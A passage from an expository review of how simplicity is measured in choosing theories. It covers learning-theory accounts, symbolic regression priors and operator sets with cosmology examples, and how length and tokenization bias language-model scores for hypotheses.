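John Norton concludes from cases like this that simplicity is only a stand-in for background facts. He argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that scientists seek simplicity as a means to truth, not as an end. Sterkenburg reports that, on Norton's account, fitting curves from simple to complex works when the error model, the choice of variables and the order of the curve families all match the facts of the case. For the van, the relevant fact might be that each extra tonne adds about the same amount of fuel per kilometre. That is a good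 physical reason to draw the straight line in litres per kilometre.

Sterkenburg replies that penalising complexity is a sensible strategy even for someone who has no idea whether the order matches the facts. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and a δ of 5%. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the penalised method's error margin is a little over half of the margin from fitting the largest class directly. If the best rule is only in the 100th, the margin is about 2% wider than with direct fitting, so the penalty can help much more than it can hurt. But this argument supports every order equally, including one based on the contrived variable w, and Sterkenburg accepts that the theory doesn't determine which order to use.

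### Ease of refutation

In *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly define simplicity by what observations could establish. They call theory P simpler than theory Q if, whenever P is true, Q is false but no observation will ever refute Q. If all ravens are black, then "some raven is not black" is false, but no number of black ravens refutes it, so "all ravens are black" is the simpler claim. The reverse does not hold, because a single white raven would refute "all ravens are black".

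The definition also covers curves. In Kelly and Genin's *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, the possible worlds are functions and an observation is a joint measurement of both variables. If the truth is a straight line, measurements of limited precision can never rule out every parabola, because the squared term could be too small to detect. But if the truth is a parabola, precise enough measurements will eventually rule out every line.

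Kelly argues for preferring simpler theories because doing so avoids unnecessary changes of mind. Someone who begins with "some raven is not black" must eventually switch to "all ravens are black" if they see only black ravens, or they would never reach the truth in the case where all ravens are black. A white raven would then force them to switch back. Someone who begins with "all ravens are black" switches at most once. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves that a truth-finding method minimises changes of mind in the worst case if and only if it always chooses the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps it while it remains the simplest.

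Whether a prediction rule eventually settles on the truth does not depend on vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) considers a case in which either all emeralds are green or they are all grue for some switching time t. A rule that predicts green until a blue emerald turns up always settles on the truth, but a rule that always expects the switch to come next never does so if all emeralds are green. People who speak in terms of grue and bleen would have to reach the same conclusion, because the argument depends only on the sequence of observations.

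But the argument does depend on which sequences are possible. Suppose there are three possibilities: emeralds stay green forever, they turn blue at a known time t and stay blue, or they turn blue at t and turn green again at some later time. Someone who starts with "all green" may have to change their mind twice, at t and again when green returns. Someone who starts with "blue from t onwards" has to change their mind at most once, so the preference for fewer changes favours grue here.

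Which hypothesis is simplest also depends on the possible observations. *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* describes a game in which nature sometimes announces a new particle by name, so "there are no more particles" is always the simplest hypothesis. With more realistic observations, the simplest hypothesis is harder to identify.

The possible observations define a topology on the possible worlds, a structure that determines which worlds count as arbitrarily close to which others. For random samples it isn't obvious which topology to use, since ten heads in a row are logically compatible with almost any bias. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, prove that under mild conditions there is exactly one topology whose open sets are the hypotheses that a statistical test can verify. A hypothesis is verifiable in this sense if, for any limit on the chance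 of error, some method stays within the limit and converges on the hypothesis if it is true. "The coin is exactly fair" is refutable but not verifiable, so it is simpler than its negation. The topology is therefore fixed once we have settled which probability distributions are possible and what we can verify about a single sample.

This invariance leaves many comparisons without an answer. Neither family of lines for the van is simpler than the other. Neither theory A nor theory B is simpler if they give different exact probabilities for the data, because observations could refute either. When a comparison does have an answer, it gives only an ordering, not a number of bits from which to calculate prior odds.

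### Weakness

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, recommends the hypothesis that rules out the least. He starts with a vocabulary, a finite set of basic facts. A statement is any set of these facts that can all be true at once. Its length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements that include it. In one of his examples, both "z" and "j and k" fit the data. "z" is shorter, but only two of the six statements he lists include it, while four include "j and k", so "j and k" is weaker.

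Bennett proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of generalising if all tasks that the vocabulary can express are equally probable. He also compared choosing the weakest hypothesis with choosing the shortest on binary addition and multiplication. Each operation has 16 lines, each with four input bits and four output bits. A program was given some of the lines and found a weakest and a shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A hypothesis succeeded if it correctly filled in a missing bit in all 16 lines. The table gives the success rates, based on 75 to 256 trials per setting.

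| Operation | Lines seen | Weakest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The first difference is well within the margin of error, but several of the others are large. However, the hypotheses were formulas in "and", "or" and "not". Exclusive-or, the basic operation in binary addition, takes a long formula in that notation. The shortest hypotheses might have done better in a language suited to the task, so the experiment is stronger evidence against description length in this language than against description length in general.

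Weakness doesn't change if we reword a hypothesis without changing what it rules out, but it does change with the vocabulary. Suppose two hypotheses fit the data, and each allows some situations that the other excludes. If we add to the vocabulary a basic fact that can hold only in situations the first allows and the second excludes, the first becomes weaker and the second stays the same. With enough such additions, we can make either hypothesis the weaker one. The assumption that all tasks are equally probable also depends on the vocabulary, as Carnap's equal shares do. Bennett notes that the conceivable hypotheses depend on the language, and suggests that future research look for vocabularies that suit particular kinds of task.

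## How do operators and weights decide which law symbolic regression finds?

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a formula that fits data. The user supplies a set of operators, such as + and sin, and a score that weighs a formula's accuracy against its complexity. Depending on these choices, the search may miss a law because the operators cannot express it, the program runs out of time before finding it, or another formula scores better. In one study of the expansion of the universe, the standard law ranked 37th among millions of candidates, and changing only the prior moved it up to fourth.

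### From trees to a single formula

A symbolic regression program stores a formula as a tree. For the straight line $\theta_0 x + \theta_1$, where each θ is a number that the program fits to the data, the top node is +, which branches to $\theta_1$ and a × node, and the × node branches to $\theta_0$ and x. This tree has five nodes, and the number of nodes is a common measure of complexity. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, mentions other measures, such as the depth of the tree, and points out that changing the measure can change which formulas rank best.

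Most programs search with a genetic algorithm. They start from random formulas, discard those that fit badly, and make new ones by altering part of a formula or swapping branches between two. The usual output is a Pareto front, which contains the most accurate formula found at each complexity. To pick one formula from the front, the user needs a rule for how much an extra node should improve accuracy. PySR, a popular program, can pick the formula where the error falls most steeply per added node.

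Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, ran PySR with its default settings on data made up of the constant 31 plus noise. In all 12 combinations of sample size and noise level, PySR chose a formula that was far too complex. A constant is the simplest possible formula, so the Pareto front contains nothing simpler for it to improve on. Their own program, which uses a Bayesian score, chose a constant every time.

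### Expressible but not found

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) removed chance from the search by generating every formula up to a fixed size. Its eight symbols were the variable x, a fitted parameter, the reciprocal, +, −, ×, ÷ and a general power. These give 5.2 million valid trees of up to ten nodes, which reduce to 134,234 different functions.

An exhaustive search can show whether another program missed a formula because its search failed or because its operators can't express it. One test used 100,000 noiseless points from a bell curve. The eight symbols include no exponential, but they can express the curve in seven nodes as $\theta_1\theta_0^{x^2}$, with $\theta_0$ equal to $1/\sqrt{e}$. The exhaustive search found this formula. According to Desmond, only one of five other programs identified the curve, using 11 nodes. PySR and another of the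 five had the same operators and ten hours on 24 processor cores, so their failure came from the search. This was a single data set, though, and the developers of the exhaustive method ran the comparison.

A bigger set of operators shortens some formulas but makes the search harder. Bartlett and colleagues found that the time to generate all formulas with c nodes from m symbols grows roughly as $(1.5m)^c$. Going from 8 to 12 symbols would therefore make generating all ten-node formulas take about 58 times as long, so a search with fixed computing time would have to stop at smaller formulas.

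### How long is tan x?

To compare formulas of different complexity, Bartlett and colleagues apply the principle of minimum description length. Their score is

$$-\ln\hat{L} + k\ln n + \sum_j \ln c_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln I_{ii} + \ln|\theta_i|\right) - \tfrac{p}{2}\ln 3$$

and lower is better. The first term measures misfit, where $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood with the best-fitting parameters. The terms after the first sum describe the p fitted parameters. $I_{ii}$ is large if a small change in parameter i spoils the fit, so a parameter that needs fine tuning costs more. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, and each nat changes the odds by a factor of e.

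The formula's structure determines two terms, $k \ln n$ and the sum over $c_j$, where the $c_j$ are whole-number constants such as the 3 in $x^3$. The number of nodes is $k$, and $n is the number of distinct symbols in the formula, not in the whole operator set. All fitted parameters count as one symbol. Desmond shows that the two terms act as a prior, with a probability of e to the minus their total. For example, $\theta_0+\theta_1 x^3$, with the cube written as repeated multiplication, has nine nodes and four symbols (+, ×, x and a parameter), so $k \ln n$ is 9 ln 4, or 12.48 nats, which matches the published figure.

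If the operator set doesn't include tangent, tan x has to be written as sin x / cos x, which has five nodes and four distinct symbols, so its structure takes $5 \log_2 4 = 10$ bits. If the set includes tan, the formula has two nodes and two distinct symbols, and its structure takes $2 \log_2 2 = 2$ bits. Including tan therefore makes the same function's prior weight $2^8 = 256$ times as large.

Weights can remove the advantage an expression gets from having its own operator. PySR lets the user set a separate complexity for each operator. If every node has complexity 1, tan x has a total complexity of 2 and sin x / cos x has 5, but raising the complexity of tan to 4 makes them equal. The user then has to decide whether tangent is four times as complex as sine.

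The rule for n also matters. If n were the size of the whole set, adding operators would lengthen even the formulas that don't use them, much as irrelevant predicates changed Carnap's probabilities. Going from eight symbols to 16 would add one bit per node, so a nine-node formula would grow by four bits more than a five-node one. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this, but only because they leave out the bits needed to state which symbols a formula uses, as they acknowledge. Without those bits, the score isn't the length of a prefix-free code. The formula "x" and a lone parameter each have one node and one symbol, so both are assigned 0 bits, which would give each a probability of 1. The odds between any two formulas are still well defined.

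### One operator for a whole calculator

Two sets of operators can express the same functions and still give them very different lengths. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, takes this to the extreme with

$$\mathrm{eml}(x, y) = e^x - \ln y$$

He reports that this operator and the constant 1 are enough to build every function on a scientific calculator. Since ln 1 = 0, $e^x$ is eml(x, 1). The logarithm takes three steps. First, eml(1, x) gives e − ln x. Then eml(e − ln x, 1) gives $e^e/x$. Finally, eml(1, $e^e/x$) gives e − (e − ln x), which is ln x.

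The result has limits. A follow-up, *Diversity of EML-type operators* (Odrzywołek, 2026), explains that "elementary" means the functions on a calculator, not the wider class in algebra that includes the solutions of every polynomial equation. Trigonometric functions need complex numbers in the intermediate steps. Machine-checked proofs support the construction, but some of the proofs for trigonometric functions need extra devices, such as taking only the real part of a result.

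The table compares the number of nodes in ordinary notation with the shortest eml trees that Odrzywołek found.

| Formula | Ordinary operators | Only eml and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $e^x$ | 2 | 3 |
| ln x | 2 | 7 |
| x − y | 3 | 11 |
| x × y | 3 | 17 |
| x + y | 3 | 19 |

With ordinary operators, x − y and x + y have the same length and so the same prior. With eml, each tree contains four distinct symbols, so every node takes 2 bits. Subtraction then takes 22 bits and addition 38, which makes the prior odds 65,536 to 1 in favour of subtraction. The notation has no definitions, so addition has to be written out in full each time a formula uses it. Odrzywołek also found that $e^x/\ln y$ works as a single operator if the constant is e. With that operator, the steps that produce x − y in 11 nodes with eml produce x ÷ y in 11 nodes.

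The longer trees also make formulas harder to find. Odrzywołek trained eml trees on data from known formulas by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. From random starting points, training recovered the formula in every run for trees two levels deep, in about a quarter of runs at three or four levels, and in under 1% at five. It failed in all 448 attempts at six levels, and Odrzywołek's tree for multiplication is eight levels deep. When training started close to the right answer, it succeeded every time, even at six levels, so the failures came from the search rather than from a limit on what the trees could express.

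### The expansion of the universe

Bartlett and colleagues applied their method to the rate H at which the universe expanded at different times. Astronomers measure time here by redshift z, the fraction by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way to us. With x = 1 + z, the standard model of cosmology implies the Friedmann equation

$$H^2 = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x^3$$

in which the constant comes from dark energy and the cubic term from matter. On data from 1,590 supernovae, this equation ranked 37th, and the winner was $\theta_0 x^x$. On 32 measurements that use old galaxies as clocks, it ranked 39th, behind the winner $\theta_0 x^2$. The leads of 4.91 and 7.12 nats correspond to odds of 136 to 1 and 1,240 to 1 against the Friedmann equation.

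For the supernovae, the scores break down as follows, in nats:

| | $\theta_0 x^x$ | $\theta_0+\theta_1x^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 706.18 | 701.85 |
| Structure | 6.93 | 12.48 |
| Parameters | 5.11 | 8.81 |
| Total | 718.22 | 723.13 |

The Friedmann equation fits 4.33 nats better than the winner, but its structure takes 5.55 nats more to describe. That difference is larger than the winner's lead, so the result depends on how the language writes a cube. Using the power operator, as $x^3$, instead of multiplying x by itself gives the equation seven nodes. Bartlett and colleagues report that this moves it from 37th to 34th place.

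We can apply the same counting rule to other languages that a cosmologist might reasonably have chosen, keeping the misfit and parameter terms fixed:

| Language | Lead of $\theta_0 x^x$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.91 nats | 136 to 1 |
| Cube written with the power operator | 4.80 nats | 121 to 1 |
| Cube as an operator of its own | 2.09 nats | 8 to 1 |
| z as the variable instead of 1 + z | 0.46 nats | 1.6 to 1 |

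The last row assumes the program can use the number 1 as a constant. In that language, every x must be written as 1 + z. The winner contains x twice and the Friedmann equation, written with a power, contains it only once, so both have nine nodes. Removing the general power from the operator set would have an even bigger effect, because the program could then write the Friedmann equation but none of the top five formulas for the supernovae.

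The two formulas predict different expansion histories, so better data can distinguish them. Matter makes up about a third of the universe's present energy, and with that value the formulas agree closely at low redshift, where most of the supernovae are. At z = 0.5, $H^2$ is 1.84 times its present value under $x^x$ and 1.79 times under the Friedmann equation. At z = 2, it is 27 times its present value under $x^x$ and 9.7 times under the Friedmann equation.

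To see how much data the method would need, Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial measurements from the Friedmann equation. With 20% errors, about the size of those in the galaxy data, the method needed roughly 1,000 measurements to rank the true equation first. With 5% errors, it needed ten. The Friedmann equation's low rank on the real data is therefore weak evidence against it.

Desmond describes a similar outcome for galaxies. Modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, explains their rotation by changing gravity or inertia at very low accelerations instead of adding dark matter. The search looked for formulas relating the observed acceleration to the acceleration that visible matter would cause. It used the eight kinds of symbol from the cosmology study plus exponentials, squares and square roots. Many formulas beat the standard MOND ones, and most of them behaved differently from MOND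 at the lowest accelerations. But the search gave the same result on artificial data generated from a MOND formula, so Desmond concludes that only better measurements can settle the question.

### Costs learned from published equations

The $k \ln n$ term treats a formula that no physicist would write as no worse than a familiar one of the same size. In 2020 Roger Guimerà and colleagues proposed learning the costs of operators from published formulas instead. In their prior, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo present it, a formula m has probability

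$$p(m) = \exp\Big[-\sum_o \left(\alpha_o n_o + \beta_o n_o^2\right)\Big]$$

where $n_o$ is the number of times operator o appears in m. The weights $\alpha_o$ and $\beta_o$ make the average count of each operator, and its variation, match those in a collection of formulas. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo admit that the choice is arbitrary in a sense, but argue that it is at least explicit. In 12 tests on data from a straight line, their program generally found the line. When the noise was very high, it chose something simpler that predicted almost as well, whereas PySR chose formulas that were far too complex.

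This prior counts operators but ignores their arrangement. It gives $\sin(\sin(x_0+x_1))$ and $\sin x_0 + \sin x_1$ the same probability, although sums of sines are common in physics and nested sines are very rare. In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) therefore adapted an n-gram model from language processing, which predicts each word from the few before it. Their version gives each node in a formula's tree a probability that depends on its parent. If a combination never occurs in the training formulas, the model uses the operator's overall frequency instead. They trained it on 161 equations, mostly from physics textbooks and Wikipedia.

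With this prior in place of $k \ln n$, and the same supernova data, $x^x$ dropped out of the top four. The new winner was equivalent to $(2x^2+1)/\theta_0$, and the Friedmann equation came fourth, 1.72 nats behind, or odds of 5.6 to 1. The Friedmann equation was not among the 161 equations, so the model hadn't memorised it. But the prior favours equations that resemble accepted physics, which would count against a true law with an unusual form. It also favours dividing the winning formula by a parameter over multiplying it by a parameter, by 0.41 nats, though the two versions make the same predictions. Bartlett and colleagues note that another collection of equations could reverse this preference.

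They also tested the prior on noisy data from five known formulas. The plain $k \ln n$ score did better on three of them: $\sqrt{x}$, a straight line, and a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{x}$. For $\sqrt{x}$, it picked the true formula every time, while the learned prior often ranked it third, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the training equations. The two did about equally well on a sine curve. The learned prior needed less data for $213.81(1-e^{-0.547x})$, a curve that levels off and could easily come from a science textbook. In a later review, Desmond says that the learned prior performs well on a variety of benchmarks, but these results are more mixed.

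### Two operator sets and two priors

Research on cosmic inflation directly tests operators and priors together. Inflation is a brief burst of accelerating expansion just after the Big Bang, and physicists want to know the energy V of the field φ that drove it. Only about three measured numbers are relevant, so the prior has a lot of influence. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) reports results both with $k \ln n$ and with an n-gram prior trained on a catalogue of published theories of inflation. Desmond describes the two operator sets, which both contain exponentials, logarithms, reciprocals and arithmetic. Set A adds sines, squares, cubes and square roots, and set B adds a general power.

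| Prior | Winner with set A | Winner with set B |
|---|---|---|
| $k \ln n$ | $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\varphi)))$ | $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\varphi)))$ |
| Learned from published theories | $\theta_0(\theta_1+(\log\varphi)^2)$ | $\theta_0\varphi^{\theta_1/\varphi}$ |

Under $k \ln n$, the same formula wins with either operator set, because both sets contain all of its operators. It is the reciprocal of four nested exponentials, so it has six nodes but only three distinct symbols, and its structure takes 9.5 bits to encode. Desmond thinks it unlikely that any sensible theory of particle physics would produce this formula. Starobinsky's model, one of the standard theories, ranks 1,272nd with set B.

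Under the learned prior, set A's winner uses the square, which set B lacks, and set B's winner uses the general power, which set A lacks. Both formulas look more like physics, but a physicist who ran only one search would not know that the answer depended on the choice of operator set.

### How practitioners defend a choice

Analysts usually justify their choice of operators by domain knowledge. Bartlett and colleagues say the choice must be based on knowledge of the field and basic properties of the data. For example, someone who studies vibrations has good reason to include sines. But this knowledge rarely settles details such as whether to include cube as an operator or whether to use z or 1 + z as the variable. These details changed the odds for the Friedmann equation by a factor of up to 85.

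Physical units can rule out some formulas, such as any that add a length to a time, but they can't rule out $x^x$ in cosmology, because $x$ there is $1 + z$, a ratio of two wavelengths that has no units.

Another check is to fit formulas to part of the data and test them on the rest. Desmond mentions looking for the complexity at which accuracy on the held-out data starts to fall. This guards against fitting noise, whichever operators are used. It is less useful for choosing between formulas that nearly agree over the whole range of the data, as the two leading candidates for the supernovae do at low redshift. Held-out data from much higher redshifts would distinguish between them.

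Guimerà and Sales-Pardo rely on the data to eventually outweigh the prior, given enough of it. But more data can't help a formula that the operators can't express, because its prior probability is zero. They also explain that with limited data and enough noise, the formula with the highest prior is selected even if another is true, and no method can then reliably recover the true one.

Running the search again with other operators is the most direct way to check whether the result depends on the language, and it requires only more computing time. If the top-ranked law changes, as it did with the learned prior for inflation, the data alone don't determine the law. If it stays the same, that may be because the runs use the same scoring rule. The nested exponentials ranked first under both operator sets because $k \ln n$ adds so little penalty for repeating a symbol.

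## How do length and tokenization affect language models' scores for hypotheses?

The three common ways to score a hypothesis written in English are counting its tokens, adding up the log-probabilities a language model gives those tokens, and asking a model for a rating. The first two generally give longer sentences lower scores, even if the extra words don't make the hypothesis less likely to be true. Both scores also depend on how the model splits text into tokens. Most of the evidence comes from quiz answers and single words, and the one study here that ranks whole hypotheses against data reports only three small tests.

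### Three ways to score a sentence

The simplest way to score a hypothesis is to count its tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a code that gives every token the same length uses about 15 bits per token. One extra token is then enough to produce the whole 15-bit shift between theories A and B. We could assign fewer bits per token, but someone would have to choose how many.

The second method adds up the tokens' log-probabilities, so predictable words lower a sentence's score slightly and surprising ones lower it a lot. If the sum includes the marker that ends a text, the probabilities of all possible texts add up to at most 1, so a sentence's negative log-probability in bits is its length in a prefix-free code. But this code is fitted to human writing, and Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*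 that learning to predict the next token does not by itself produce Solomonoff's weights.

The third method is to ask the model to judge the hypotheses. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) shows a model two sentences labelled A and B, asks which one follows the norms of standard Ukrainian, and compares the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". *Are language models rational?* (2024) measures a model's degree of belief in a claim by the probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that", followed by the claim, though it notes that a model can also agree in other words. Another option is to ask for a number, such as a probability in percent. These ratings have no automatic penalty for length, because the answer is a letter, a word or a number however long the hypothesis is.

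### What dividing by length corrects and distorts

Many researchers divide the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, so that long answers are not scored lower just for being long. One reason is that models may assign some probability to irrelevant words at every step. If a model assigns them 10% each time, a 20-token sentence loses about 3 bits and a 5-token sentence loses less than 1, regardless of content. After division by length, both lose 0.15 bits per token.

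But dividing by the number of tokens also rewards padding. A hypothesis of 10 tokens at 5 bits each totals 50 bits. Adding a stock phrase of 6 very predictable tokens that total 9 bits brings it to 59 bits, which makes the padded version 512 times less probable. Yet its average falls from 5 bits per token to about 3.7, so it gets a better score. Averages also aren't description lengths, because any number of sentences can average 3 bits per token, so the values of 2 to the minus the average can add up to more than 1.

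In practice, the effect of dividing depends on the questions. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tested several scores on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest version of GPT-3 got right when it chose the best-scoring answer.

| Questions | Sum | Average per token | Relative to a generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
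| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

Averaging token log-probabilities instead of summing them raises accuracy by almost 20 points on HellaSwag but lowers it by 6.5 on ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers on ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which summing favours.

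The last column shows their own method, which divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic opening such as "because". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels. By Bayes' theorem, this score ranks hypotheses by how probable they make the text of the question, so it keeps the likelihood and discards the prior. This often helps in a quiz, but not when someone wants the model to supply a prior.

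### Why a probable sentence is not a probable truth

A language model's probability for a sentence estimates how often people would write it in that context, but people don't write down facts in proportion to how often those facts are true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) mentions a study which found that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

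Wagner and Abend also describe three different probabilities that a model could give for a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text may output "heads" more often than that, if people tend to write it more often. A model trained to guess correctly should output "heads" every time, since no other strategy is right more often. Only a model that states the probability in its answer has a reason to produce 60%. Developers usually train chat models to give good answers, so these models' token probabilities may be closer to the second case. On this view, a token probability of nearly 100% for an answer doesn't imply high confidence that the answer is correct.

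Language models can even give impossible events higher probabilities than possible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about impossible events, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", with sentences about unlikely but possible ones, such as an explorer giving the ticket. Under certain conditions, every model tested did worse than chance at giving the possible event the higher probability. The models included Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which are now about two years old, so newer ones may do better.

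Adding a detail to a claim usually lowers the probability a language model assigns to the sentence and can never raise the probability that the claim is true, but these probabilities may fall by very different amounts. "The bridge fell because a bolt rusted, and bolts are made of metal" is practically as likely to be true as its first half, yet the second half might lower the sentence's log probability by 20 bits. Adding the word "not" lowers the log probability by perhaps a few bits, but it can make a claim that was almost certainly true almost certainly false.

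A simplicity prior also penalizes details, so some penalty for length is intended. But a language model penalizes a detail according to how unexpected its wording is, whether or not the detail adds anything to the theory.

### One meaning, many wordings

A claim's probability of being uttered is divided among all the ways of saying it, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface-form competition. In one of their examples, the question is which North American nation has the most people. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 correctly chooses "USA". If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it chooses "Canada", because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A."

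Their COPA example is closer to a choice between hypotheses, since it asks why a bar closed. GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability from about −16 to −20. With natural logarithms, that is a factor of about 55, or nearly 6 bits. When Holtzman and colleagues instead measured the probability that the bar closed given each time, both versions scored about −12. So the wording affected the hypothesis's prior probability much more than the probability of the data given the hypothesis.

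*Apples to Apples?* (2026) warns against treating all such differences as errors. Paraphrases are often similar in meaning but not identical, so there is no theoretical reason for a model to give them similar probabilities. The two closing times, 3 and 3:30, do differ in meaning, but half an hour seems unlikely to account for a factor of 55.

This splitting lowers the scores of long hypotheses more because they can be worded in more ways. If ten words in a hypothesis each have one equally common synonym, there are 1,024 ways to state it, and each version gets 1/1,024 of the hypothesis's total probability, a loss of 10 bits. Comparing single sentences therefore gives a 10-bit advantage to a rival hypothesis that people always state in the same words.

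To remove this advantage, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings, as Solomonoff's method does for all the programs with the same output. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups a specified list of phrases by meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group, and tracks the probability that falls outside the list. Wagner and Abend point out that the grouping can be difficult. It isn't obvious where "probably heads" belongs, and a realistic text may describe many events at once.

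*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when splitting probability among paraphrases can't change a model's choice. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. All other strings share the remaining 0.10, so even if every one of them meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45 and "whirlpool bath" would still win. Listing the options in the prompt pushes most of the probability onto them. With instruction-tuned models and two worked examples in the prompt, paraphrases could have changed the choice in at most 5% of cases.

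This remedy doesn't work for freely worded theories. If two theories have sentence probabilities of $2^{-50}$ and $2^{-60}$, nearly all the probability lies on other strings, so the test can't rule anything out. Listing the theories in the prompt would help, but the scores would then be ratings of the listed options, not measures of description length.

To separate the effect of wording from that of knowledge, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained a billion-parameter model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back. Both should have learned nearly the same facts, unless the translation lost some. On HellaSwag in its original wording, the first model scored 44.5% and the second 40.1%. The gap on ARC-Easy was 2.3 points.

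Janeiro and colleagues then gave every answer, right or wrong, up to five paraphrases and scored it by its most probable version. The gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the second model moved ahead by 1.3 points. The small English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points when they paraphrased only the correct answers and fell by about 12 when they paraphrased only the wrong ones. Taking the most probable of several wordings almost automatically favours the answers that were paraphrased, so the size of these changes is more informative than their direction.

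In an early comparison on ARC-Easy, dividing scores by length widened the gap between an English model and a Spanish model trained on a translation of the same text. The English model led by 5.3 points with the summed score and by 8.0 with the average per token. When both models had to write their own answers, they scored almost the same, at 33.1% and 33.2%.

Scoring a hypothesis by the most probable of several wordings resembles measuring a theory by its shortest program. Adding the probabilities of six wordings instead could raise the score by at most 2.6 bits, because the total can't exceed six times the largest probability. The larger risk is that the list omits a wording to which the model would have given a higher probability.

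### How vocabulary sets the price of a word

A model's tokenizer determines how many tokens a word takes up. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with a vocabulary of single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. A common word such as "hello" may become one token, while a rarer word stays in two or more pieces. If a theory uses a technical term ten times and the term takes three tokens instead of one, the theory is 20 tokens longer. A vocabulary entry therefore shortens the theories that use it, as a primitive does in a logical notation.

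The same string can usually be split into tokens in many ways. "Hello" has 16 possible segmentations if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its segmentations, but models train mostly on the standard one, and researchers normally score only that. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

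Estimates suggest that leaving out the other segmentations usually changes a hypothesis's score very little. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, sampled segmentations at random and weighted them to estimate the total probability across all segmentations. In most cases, the resulting log-likelihood was within 0.5% of the standard score, which is half a bit for a 100-bit hypothesis. The difference was larger for text with long, complex words, which scientific hypotheses often contain. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* also found that the standard segmentation has practically all of the estimated probability in the cases it examined.

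These results concern a model that already has its vocabulary. Training with a different vocabulary would have produced a different model, which might give the same string a different probability. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this effect in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. Directly comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because the words inside are more common. But the tokenization algorithm adds entries in order and stops at an arbitrary number, so the last few it accepts should be much like the first few it leaves out.

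Lesci and colleagues trained a 57-million-parameter model with a vocabulary cut off at 32,000 entries and examined 5,000 strings near the cutoff. They fitted a line to the log-probabilities on each side and measured the jump between the lines at the cutoff. There, strings with their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72 nats, and strings without one had −10.60. Having its own token therefore raised a string's log-probability by 2.88 nats, or 4.2 bits, making the string about 17 times as probable. With WordPiece, a different tokenization method, the effect was 2.51 nats. In an 850-million-parameter model, it was about 1 nat, or 1.4 bits.

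They also prove that the effect would be zero in a perfect model, and that it starts at roughly the logarithm of the vocabulary size in an untrained model that treats all tokens alike. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 15 bits, the same number of bits per token as in the plain token count. Training therefore moves a model away from counting tokens and towards a score that ignores tokenization, but some of the effect remained in these models. It fell sharply early in training and then slowly grew again, and it differed little between the models with 340 million and 850 million parameters.

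If every use of a word outside the vocabulary added 1.4 bits, 11 uses would produce the 15-bit shift between A and B. This probably overstates the effect on a real hypothesis, because a model can predict a word more easily once it has appeared in the text, much as a definition shortens later uses of a term. Lesci and colleagues measured averages over ordinary English text, mostly in models far smaller than those in use today, so we can't tell from their results how much a particular theory would gain or lose.

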